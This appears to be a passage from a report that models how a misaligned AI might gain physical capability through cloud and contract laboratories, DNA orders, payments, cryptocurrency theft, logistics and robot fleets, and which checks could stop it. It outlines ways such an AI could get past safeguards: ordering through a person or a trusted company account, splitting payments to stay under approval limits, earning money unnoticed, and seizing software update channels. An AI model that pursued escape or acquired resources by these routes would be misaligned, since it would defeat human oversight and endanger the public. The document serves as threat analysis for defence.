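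Outside access to laboratories may also grow. A bill in Congress would have the National Science Foundation set up a national network of cloud laboratories, according to the *Cloud LAB Act* (2026), a summary by the NSCEB, a US commission on biotechnology. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) discusses linking automated laboratories so that each task goes to one with the right equipment, price and availability. A shared network would make it easier for an AI with one valid account to use many sites.

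### A short path to new physical capability?

A cloud laboratory comes closer than most equipment to giving an AI all five conditions of reach. An accepted customer has a connection, a valid account, detailed digital readings and robots to do the work. The results also persist, because closing the account does not erase what the AI has learned. *The Risks and Rewards of Embodying Artificial Intelligence with Cloud‐Based Laboratories* (2025) predicts that AI in charge of such laboratories will achieve results in weeks instead of years.

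The Ginkgo project took six months to improve a mixture that biologists already knew how to make. It did use one of the shortcuts that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, running many rough tests at once, but this worked because each test was cheap and quick. Much of biology doesn't allow that. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer as soon as an AI proposes one. A biomedical test is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer. This supports the journalist Timothy B. Lee's view that experiments would slow down even a very intelligent AI.

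Cloud laboratories are also much better suited to running experiments than to producing materials in quantity. Each of Ginkgo's reactions was smaller than a drop of water, and the project's nearly 150,000 measurements used only about three litres of mixture in total. Brockmann and colleagues think it highly unlikely that anyone could produce chemical or biological weapons on a military scale in a cloud laboratory without being detected. They expect misuse to help mainly with developing and testing weapons, so large-scale production and delivery would remain separate obstacles.

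Remote experiments also depend on practical skill that scientists seldom write down. *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button*, by Brockmann and colleagues, says, drawing partly on Arias and Taylor, that users still need laboratory experience to set a sensible objective and foresee where an experiment might fail. Someone at the bench can also spot a mistake sooner than a remote customer can, and some techniques have no suitable robot. The LessWrong post *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* discusses how hard it is to translate a human procedure into steps for a machine, and remarks that visitors to biology laboratories are sure to see robots sitting idle.

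AI may supply some of this expertise. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents on specialized biological software in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study published in June. The agents could carry out the first steps of using the software, which might help people without the usual training. The researchers recommend further tests of what agents can design, and there is still a large gap between operating a program and making something in a laboratory. RAND's Steph Guerra said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that AI's biological abilities were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The same week, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, a step in developing drugs.

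An AI that lacks laboratory skills could also hire a contract research laboratory, which carries out experiments for other organizations and accepts orders by email. In 2019 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described these laboratories as essentially a labour-intensive manual service, even where they had machines to help. Their technicians can handle unusual procedures that would not be worth programming into a robot. For this reason, the Effective Altruism Forum post treats contract laboratories as the greater worry for many sensitive kinds of work. Ginkgo also relied on an outside company when it needed DNA in bulk.

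An AI with money and a believable identity could get experiments done even if every cloud laboratory closed, because it could hire a contract laboratory. That requires little digitization beyond email and a bank transfer. Robots in a cloud laboratory would let it run far more experiments, with fewer people in a position to become suspicious. A cloud laboratory is probably the most direct way to get thousands of similar measurements, but a contract laboratory is likely to be more direct for a few difficult experiments. Neither gives an AI a workforce or a factory, and knowing how to make something is of limited use without them.

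### Checks on customers and experiments

Cloud laboratories largely decide for themselves how carefully to check an order. According to an article carried by softnews, the laboratories say they review all planned experiments and can flag or reject any that look illegal or dangerous. They also argue that misuse is easier to spot in a laboratory that records everything digitally. That is true only if a person or a program examines the records. Filippa Lentzos, a biosafety expert at King's College London, says in the same article that the laboratories claim to work only with trusted partners but are very keen to expand their market.

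*Safe-SDL* (2026) reports that Emerald's technical safeguards include verifying logins, encrypting messages and comparing each command with a set of authorized experiments. Login checks and encryption help keep intruders out, but they don't show what a customer with a valid account intends to do. Brockmann and colleagues warn that limited screening might not deter a determined customer who can hide their identity and purpose.

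*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap published in July 2026, concludes that current biosecurity policy does not address the combination of capable AI and remote laboratories. It discusses proposals to make cloud laboratories verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and to set up a security consortium like the one that DNA manufacturers formed.

Export controls cover part of the process. A customer may need a licence to send certain materials to a laboratory abroad, and the laboratory may need one to send products back. Information is harder to classify. Brockmann and colleagues think that the code for an experiment is unlikely to count as controlled technology, and that many of the results could qualify for an exemption for basic research.

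### Screening DNA orders

Many biological experiments require DNA that a company makes to order. Governments have focused more on these companies than on cloud laboratories, because a customer who cannot get the DNA may be unable to start the experiment. To screen an order, the supplier checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the DNA, and compares the requested sequence with known hazards.

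The United States has repeatedly changed its rules on nucleic acid screening. The government revised its voluntary guidance in 2023, then made screening a condition of federal research funding (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). A new executive order cancelled that requirement in mid-2025. The executive branch has since issued another policy, which Newsroom America noted on 23 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the policy covers federally funded science, but that Congress has not extended the requirement to everyone else. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want to sell to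 American customers.

Many companies already screen synthetic DNA orders voluntarily. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, cites an expert estimate that 20 percent of orders still go unscreened, and nobody formally oversees how well companies screen the rest. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio sets goals for 2030. It wants more than 80 percent of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or desktop machines for making it, to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of suppliers to recognize hazardous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry meets both goals, some suppliers will still not screen properly, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep buyers from finding out which ones they are.

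AI makes DNA sequences harder to screen, because screening programs have traditionally looked for resemblance to known hazards, and AI can design a sequence that functions like a known hazard but looks quite different. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* recommends programs that also assess what a sequence would do, and proposes that automated laboratories send DNA designs to these programs before making anything.

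Customer screening would obstruct an AI with no legal identity, unless the AI found a person to place the order. It would do very little to stop a misaligned AI that already bought supplies for a reputable drug company, because the company and its account would both be genuine. Sequence screening does not depend on who places the order, so it is more useful against an AI that people have trusted with an account. Similar checks on cloud laboratory protocols would have the same advantage.

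An AI that broke into a laboratory's own computers might avoid both kinds of check. Biotechnology has no critical infrastructure designation of its own in the United States. *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (Starks, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced a bill in September that would direct CISA to strengthen the biotechnology industry's cyber defences.

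## Payments and financial markets

An AI would have to pay to rent servers or hire a contract laboratory, but it could do so without moving anything physical, because most money exists only as entries in the records of banks and payment companies. An intruder who changes those records to move $1,000 from one account to another has transferred the money, whereas changing the tank level on a waterworks' screen doesn't change the amount of water in the tank.

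Shares and bonds are mostly electronic records too. British payment systems handle more than £400 billion a day, and the register of who owns securities settles over £1 trillion, according to the Bank of England.

Software can have an effect in finance without controlling physical equipment such as a motor or valve, but making that effect last is harder. A bank balance has value only while banks, courts and shops honour it. A bank can also often undo a fraudulent transfer by correcting its records if it acts before the money has gone elsewhere, which is not possible with physical damage such as a burst pipe.

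### What can stop a payment

Banks have to check who their customers are, and an AI has no legal identity, so it would have to use an account belonging to a person or company, or impersonate one. Payments and trades also take time to become final. Shares sold on a US exchange normally change hands one business day after the trade. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment they suspect is fraudulent for up to 72 hours longer than usual.

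If a bank misses a fraud, a court can freeze the account that received the money. Governments can freeze much larger sums. In 2022 the United States, the European Union and their allies froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. If a nuclear-armed state can lose access to its reserves, an AI could lose access to a fortune held in ordinary banks once the authorities knew that the AI controlled the money.

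Cryptocurrency avoids some of these checks. Many computers jointly maintain a public ledger, called a blockchain, and any person or program with the right secret key can spend the coins recorded there. Stablecoins, whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value such as one dollar, are easier to control because the largest issuers can freeze them.

| Kind of money | Identity checks | Reversing a payment | Freezing the money |
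|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposit | On the account holder | Possible if the receiving bank still has the money | Banks, courts and governments can |
| Card | On the cardholder and the shop | Often possible through a disputed-payment claim | The bank can block the card |
| Stablecoin | Usually at exchanges, but not to hold coins | Rarely possible | The largest issuers can |
| Bitcoin | Usually at exchanges, but not to hold coins | Practically impossible | Only a company that holds the coins for a customer can |
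| Cash | None for most purchases | Only by getting the notes back | Police can seize the notes |

### Money an AI could hold and earn

An AI without its own account can still act through a company's account if the company lets it. In a survey of financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 46 percent of full respondents said they had AI agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2 percent had given agents broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These percentages count firms, so a firm whose agent pays small invoices counts as much as one whose agent trades bonds.

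Payment companies are building systems that let consumers' AI agents spend money. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the customer signs a digital "mandate" that states what the agent may buy. Visa and Mastercard have developed their own versions, in which the agent uses a substitute for the customer's card number. These systems could restrain a misaligned AI better than a shared password does, because the bank can tell when an agent is paying and can revoke its permission without closing the customer's account.

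A system called x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in 2025, is better suited to software with no bank account. A program requests data or computing from a website, receives a price and pays in stablecoins. The seller doesn't need to open an account for the buyer or know the buyer's identity.

Regulators have not settled who is liable when an agent makes a bad payment. Some financial institutions restrict outsiders' automated access to customer accounts. Business Quarter says firms will need to establish which agent started a payment, whom it represented and what it was authorized to do. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that AI payments and trading had exposed potential gaps in the rules. Seers points out in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* that the Bank had insisted for years that the existing rules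 were enough.

Karnofsky's population of AI workers would earn much of its money. An AI selling computer code under a person's name would do real work for willing customers, and its income would look like anyone else's. If an AI could wait, earning money would probably be safer than stealing it, because nobody would be looking for money it had earned.

### Stealing from a central bank

On 4 February 2016, thieves hacked into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. They used its codes for SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks, to send 35 orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept an account. They tried to steal up to $1 billion, according to Radio Free Asia's *Bangladesh Sues Philippine Bank Over $81 Million Cyber Heist*.

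The New York Fed rejected all 35 orders at first. Reuters (2016) reported that hours later the Fed approved four that it had blocked for lacking required information, and these sent $81 million to the Philippines. A fifth sent $20 million to Sri Lanka, where a bank caught the money and returned it. According to an internal Bangladesh Bank document described by Fortune (2016), the Fed stopped other transfers because of questions about the recipients. Bangladeshi officials also said that a spelling mistake had cost the thieves millions.

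The timing helped the thieves keep the rest. Bangladesh Bank could not reach anyone in New York by phone over the weekend, and its SWIFT connection was down until Monday 8 February. Staff did not find the payments until that day, when they sent frantic requests to stop them, according to Financial Advisor's *Printer error triggered race to halt $1B cyber heist*. The money had gone to accounts under fake names at a bank branch in the Manila area, and much of it was quickly withdrawn. Bangladesh had recovered only about $15 million by the time it sued in 2019, as *Bangladesh sues Philippine bank over cyber heist at New York Fed* reports.

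Missing details, a misspelling and doubts about the recipients stopped more than 90 percent of the attempted theft. An AI would be unlikely to misspell a name or leave out a required field, so checks that catch those errors would do little against it. But the thieves also needed accounts in the Philippines and people to withdraw the money, which an AI could not get just by avoiding those errors.

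### Stealing cryptocurrency

Thieves can steal cryptocurrency with fewer accomplices. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds coins and pays them out according to its code, so a mistake in the code may let a stranger take the coins.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported testing ten AI models on simulated copies of 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited since 2020. Together, the models successfully attacked 207 of them and took $550 million in simulated money. Some of the original attacks may have been in the models' training data. On contracts that attackers first exploited after the training data ended, three of the models took a combined $4.6 million in simulated money.

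The researchers then gave two models 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The search cost $3,476 with GPT-5, leaving a profit of $218. That is too little to fund a takeover, but both models are now more than a year old. In February 2026, OpenAI and the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm reported that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on a different set of theft tasks, compared with about a third for GPT-5. All these thefts were simulated.

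Real thefts have been much larger. In February 2025, North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI, which published the addresses that held the coins and asked exchanges to block them. Anyone can follow stolen coins on a public ledger, so the difficult part is exchanging them for something useful. North Korea's hackers have a government and experienced money launderers to help them. A lone AI would have to find its own helpers, although some companies that rent out servers accept cryptocurrency directly.

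A theft the size of the one from Bangladesh Bank would pay for a great deal of computing and laboratory work, and for people to act on an AI's behalf. It would not pay for an advanced chip factory, which can cost more than $20 billion. Even with enough money for a factory, the AI would need the suppliers and skilled workers that Cotra and Lee disagree about.

### Two accidents with trading programs

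An AI could also disrupt the financial system, deliberately or by mistake. Much simpler programs have already done so by mistake.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what traders call the Flash Crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that traders were already nervous when a fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company's program set its selling pace by trading volume, regardless of price. As high-speed trading firms passed contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster.

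The fund's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. During those minutes, investors selling to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 in total, 13 times as many as on the previous three days, while investors buying to increase theirs bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that buyers began to return and the price recovered, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

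The five-second pause did not cover individual shares, and many firms stopped trading those at about the same time. According to the official report (reposted by the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010), trades can then go through at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers post only because they have to offer something. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of moments earlier, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed.

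The US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in an accident on 1 August 2012. It had incorrectly installed new code in the system that sent its orders to exchanges, which set off an old, defective function. The system no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. The SEC found that in 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have.

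Knight's staff had to stop the orders themselves. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the firm had not connected its risk-monitoring program to the order system, so the orders continued while technicians looked for the fault. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight needed a $400 million rescue within a week.

Knight's accident is the closer parallel to a misaligned AI inside a company. The exchanges accepted the orders because Knight had permission to trade, and they would have done the same if an AI had chosen to send them.

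Disruption from a deliberate attack could last much longer than either accident, especially if the attack corrupted banks' records along with the backups. Employers might be unable to pay wages, and shops might be unable to take cards. The disruption would be wide, but governments have closed financial systems before and reopened them. President Roosevelt shut every bank in the United States for about a week in March 1933, and the US stock exchanges closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI that wrecked the payment system would also lose the use of any money it held there, which would make it harder to buy what it needed.

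### AI traders and shared suppliers

Central banks also worry about AI agents that follow their instructions but all react the same way. If many agents sell the same asset or move deposits out of the same bank, officials have less time to respond. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026), Breeden has said that some models might also drift from their original goals, and compared them to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching.

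Researchers are still testing how serious the danger of herding is. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported in April that the Bank was running simulations. One project, with the Bank for International Settlements, uses AI agents as portfolio managers in artificial markets. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that AI traders might also collude.

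Firms that buy AI from the same supplier share another weakness, because one faulty update or misaligned model could affect many banks at once, as with shared suppliers of industrial equipment. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey, reported that 75 percent of firms said they already used AI and that a third of the uses came from outside suppliers. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, examined how critical these suppliers were, how concentrated the market was, and how easily a bank could replace one.

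By August 2026, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, had told G20 finance ministers that the cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for global finance. He urged firms to prepare for disruption that hit several of them, or a technology they shared, at the same time (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, said recent incidents further showed how hard it is to control individual AI agents and groups of them.

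These warnings are based mostly on past crashes, experiments and incidents outside finance. The Bank's committee considers the use of AI agents in systemically important financial functions limited so far, so there has been little chance to see how the agents behave in a crisis.

In October the Financial Stability Board (FSB) issued final guidance that firms should decide in advance, based on risk, which of their AI agents' actions need human approval. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) notes that the FSB dropped a suggestion from its draft that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like humans. The FSB's decisions are not legally binding.

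Requiring human approval for everything an agent does would defeat much of the purpose of using agents, and Breeden has called it "unlikely to be realistic", as quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Requiring approval only for large payments is more practical. But an agent could avoid this check by splitting one large payment into many small ones, so a bank would also have to monitor the total.

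### Trading halts and settlement delays

After the Flash Crash, the SEC approved rules to stop trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five. The halts applied on every US exchange, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), so traders could not keep trading the stock on another one. US exchanges now also reject trades outside a moving price band, and they halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, which happened four times in March 2020.

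A trading halt slows people and programs down, but it also relies on software, since the exchange's computers measure the price and refuse orders. Halts work against panicking investors and faulty trading firms because neither controls the exchange. An AI that controlled the exchange's computers could cancel a halt, or keep imposing halts to stop anyone from trading. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, the Bank of England is also considering emergency "kill switches" for markets in which AI has gone wrong. A dependable switch would have to work even when the exchange's own software did not.

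A settlement delay gives staff time to question a payment, if someone is there to do it. Bangladesh Bank lost much of that time to a weekend. The delays are also getting shorter. The United States cut settlement of share trades from two business days to one in May 2024, and the European Union and Britain plan to do the same in October 2027. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds. They also have to check that the recipient's name matches the account, which catches some mistakes and frauds before the money leaves. But there is almost no time to stop a fraudulent payment that passes this check.

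### Cash in Sweden

Cash can keep small purchases going when cards and bank transfers fail. In Sweden it now accounts for only about one in ten purchases, but worries about war and cyberattacks have led the authorities to reconsider the move away from cash. In November 2024 the government began sending every household a booklet on preparing for a crisis or war, which advised people to keep at least a week's supply of cash in different denominations. A month later, a government inquiry proposed requiring some businesses and public bodies to accept cash.

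Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, has pressed for shops that sell essentials to take cash. It also worked with banks and retailers to let people buy food, medicine and fuel by card when the network is down, with a target date of July 2026. The shop's terminal stores the payment and sends it later, so somebody has to bear the loss if the customer lacks the money.

Cash would help most in the first days of an outage, when households would need more banknotes but cash machines might not work. Shops would still need electricity and deliveries, and large companies could hardly pay one another in banknotes. But a fault in a bank's computers cannot erase banknotes kept at home, and an AI would need a person to spend them.

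## Logistics, vehicles and robots

An AI that bought servers, chemicals or machine parts would need someone to deliver them. People and machines do the lifting, driving and repairs, but software determines much of what they carry, where it goes and when. An intruder who controls that software can stop or redirect goods without controlling the vehicles.

### How software directs goods

Suppose a factory is importing machine parts in a shipping container. Before the ship docks, the shipping line sends the port an electronic list of the cargo. The terminal's software decides the order in which cranes unload the containers and where each one waits in the yard. Customs officers clear the parts on a computer, the factory's haulier books a time slot, and the gate opens for a driver with the right release code. At the warehouse, another program records which shelf holds each box and sends a worker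 or a robot to fetch it.

A large terminal may hold tens of thousands of containers that look much the same. If the records disappear, the cranes still work, but nobody knows which ones to lift.

Between 2011 and 2013, hackers working for drug traffickers broke into the computers of companies at the Belgian port of Antwerp, located containers with drugs hidden inside, and obtained the release codes. The traffickers' drivers then collected the containers before the real hauliers arrived. The hackers did not have to control a crane or a truck, but they did need drivers. An AI with a valid code could hire a haulage company, whose driver would have little reason to be suspicious.

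### Maersk without its computers

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware cut off the Danish shipping group Maersk, which controlled about 15 percent of the world's container-ship capacity, from its applications and data. The malware had spread from compromised Ukrainian tax-accounting software. The CIA attributed the attack to hackers connected with Russian military intelligence, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. Ukraine was the main victim, and Maersk was one of about 7,000 companies affected.

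Maersk's ships sailed normally throughout, but its chief executive said affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days. Its Los Angeles terminal stayed closed longer, until 1 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017). The Alliance for Securing Democracy says the malware affected 76 ports, but that was roughly the number of terminals Maersk ran. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* gives a more plausible figure of 17. Some of those terminals had to find extra space for export containers because they could not look up their bookings.

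Privacy International's *Modest savings on security cost billions in remediation after NotPetya* describes how Maersk staff took new bookings through WhatsApp and personal email and tracked them on paper and in spreadsheets. Meanwhile, technicians reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Maersk's chairman said this would normally take at least six months and that the company's volume fell by only 20 percent during the work, Supply Chain Dive reports. Business was back to normal after two weeks, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million.

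The recovery also took luck. NotPetya had wiped nearly every copy of the directory Maersk's computers used to check which users and machines to trust. One copy survived at an office in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected that office before the malware arrived.

### A pipeline that its owner shut down

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of its office computers. Criminals had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, and had encrypted the company's business systems. As far as anyone knew, they had not reached the pipeline's controls.

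Colonial itself stopped the flow, in case the malware spread to the pipeline's controls. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators that staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had closed all 5,500 miles of pipeline 15 minutes later. Any employee had the authority to stop work for safety reasons. Blount's testimony appears in *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), published by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

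Within hours Colonial was running some local lines manually. Employees collected readings along the route by hand and drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline. The government let truck drivers work longer hours and carry more fuel. Motorists still panicked, and some filled bags with petrol. The company began returning the whole system to service on the evening of 12 May. It had paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins. A month after the attack, Colonial was still restoring some of its finance systems.

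An AI could cause this kind of stoppage without knowing anything about pumps or valves, if it could make the operators distrust their computers. But the operators' caution would also hinder an AI trying to run the pipeline. Once the staff had shut the pipeline down and started checking it by hand, an intruder in the office network had very little left to control.

### An update with no attacker behind it

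On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed computers running Windows and kept them from restarting properly. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, which buy security software because an intrusion would do so much harm.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that could no longer start had no way to download the correction. Technicians had to restart many of the machines by hand and delete the file, sometimes walking from one screen to the next. Nearly all the affected computers were working again after about ten days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

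Some airlines wrote out boarding passes by hand. Delta had a harder problem because it had lost track of its crews. It had aircraft and pilots, but its scheduling software could not match them fast enough after so many changes. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million.

The faulty file went to millions of computers because their owners had allowed CrowdStrike to update them automatically. An AI that controlled such a channel could do more than crash the machines, although a crash on this scale would show immediately that something was wrong.

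### Five weeks without cars

In 2025 a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) halted its factories for much longer than NotPetya had halted Maersk's terminals. JLR shut down its systems after discovering the intrusion and stopped production at the start of September. It began a phased restart on 8 October, and output took several more weeks to recover. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades such incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations.

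Most of those organizations were suppliers with nobody to buy their parts, dealers with too few cars to sell, or local businesses that depended on the factories. They had not been hacked themselves. Some suppliers laid off workers, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR to support the supply chain. The company restored its systems for paying invoices and distributing spare parts before it started building cars again.

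People can improvise without software much better in some parts of a supply chain than in others. Maersk's staff could book a container by text message, but a car factory needs thousands of different parts to arrive in the right order.

### Machines that accept remote commands

An AI could also try to control the machines that move goods. The table gives recent figures for the main kinds, though they come from different years and count different things. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in mid-2025. The industrial robot figure is from the International Federation of Robotics, and the estimate of humanoid shipments is from the research firm Omdia. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gives the size of the largest US driverless taxi fleet.

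| Machine | How many | Who can move it remotely | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots | More than 1 million at Amazon | The company's fleet software, which sets routes for a whole floor | Repair robots, pick up dropped goods, handle awkward items |
| Industrial robots | About 4.7 million in use at the end of 2024 | Usually the factory's own controllers; some suppliers can log in | Program them, change tools, bring parts, clear jams |
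| Driverless taxis | About 4,000 at Waymo in October 2026 | The company, which can set destinations and tell cars to park | Charge, clean, repair and tow them |
| Driverless trucks | Aurora, a US operator, planned more than 200 by the end of 2026 | The company, which sets routes; remote staff advise the truck | Load, refuel and inspect them, change tyres |
| Humanoid robots | About 13,000 shipped in 2025 | The owner, and on some models the maker | Supervise and repair them, often replace or charge batteries |
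| Automated container terminals | 53 in 2021, about 4 percent of world capacity | The terminal's software and crane drivers in a control room | Secure containers on ships, repair cranes and vehicles |

The number of machines is a poor guide to what a misaligned AI could reach through them. Factories have more than a thousand times as many robots as Waymo has cars, but most factory robots are bolted to the floor and repeat one task. A robotaxi can go almost anywhere in its city, but it cannot pick up a box, and Waymo has hired food-delivery workers to close doors that passengers leave open, as Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*.

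Waymo's fleet is growing quickly, and the company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company completed more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, and that nearly half of the miles its cars now drive in the state are without a passenger. Those empty cars already travel on instructions from software alone.

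### Who can steer a robotaxi?

Waymo's cars sometimes send a remote assistant a request for advice about a confusing scene. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, roughly one for every 43. About half were in the Philippines. The company told US senator Ed Markey that assistants do not steer or drive. Some American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they have done this only in training.

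Senator Markey warned that hostile actors who physically took over an overseas centre might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", as quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). If Waymo's account is right, these actors could give the cars bad advice but not drive them. Waymo's central systems are a more serious concern because they have more authority than any remote assistant does.

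Waymo used that authority during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Its cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but some also sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. The company then directed the whole fleet to pull over and park, and later updated the cars' software to change how they behave in power cuts, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

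A fleet-wide command to park is a sensible safety feature, but it also lets one message move hundreds of vehicles. A software update can have a larger effect because it changes how a car decides where to drive, so an AI that controlled Waymo's updates would not need the remote assistants to influence the cars.

### When a fleet stops

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on the streets of Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads. Passengers waited up to two hours. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., and officials and company staff went out to the cars, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police reported no injuries and blamed a system failure. CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* cites reports of at least three related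 accidents and of in-car emergency systems that did not work properly.

Baidu had about 1,000 robotaxis in Wuhan, so the fault stopped perhaps a tenth of them. China suspended new robotaxi permits industry-wide and resumed issuing them after a safety review ended in late June. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that neither Baidu nor the government had publicly explained the cause by then. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the same fault could stop all 1,000.

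In San Francisco, firefighters and police had to move some of Waymo's cars during the power cut. The city's emergency management director complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". According to an analysis from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam could therefore mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's software treats each car separately.

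Fleets can also fail for more ordinary reasons. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, and that one caught fire after driving over a lit firework.

In all these cases the vehicles stopped, which is usually the safest response when a car's software can't handle a situation. An AI that wanted to obstruct a city could therefore do it by causing a fairly crude fault. To keep the same fleet moving for days, it would need people to charge and tow the cars.

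### Security flaws in moving machines

Researchers have shown that outsiders can sometimes take control of vehicles and robots as well as stop them. In 2015 two researchers remotely cut the power to a Jeep on a motorway while a journalist was driving it, and they could also operate its brakes and steering at low speed. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. These were ordinary cars with drivers, so counting only driverless vehicles underestimates how many someone might interfere with through software.

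In 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a flaw in several models made by Unitree, one of the largest producers of humanoid and four-legged robots. Someone within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, which could then take over others nearby. The attack could spread through a warehouse full of Unitree machines without any internet connection, though few places yet have enough of them close together for that to matter much.

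Researchers at the Polytechnic University of Milan and the security company Trend Micro showed in 2017 that an intruder could make a factory robot's arm miss its mark by a few millimetres while its operator saw nothing unusual. An error that small could weaken every part the robot made. Congressional investigators reported in 2024 that some Chinese-made cranes at US ports had cellular modems the ports had not asked for. The investigators did not show that anyone had used a modem to move a crane.

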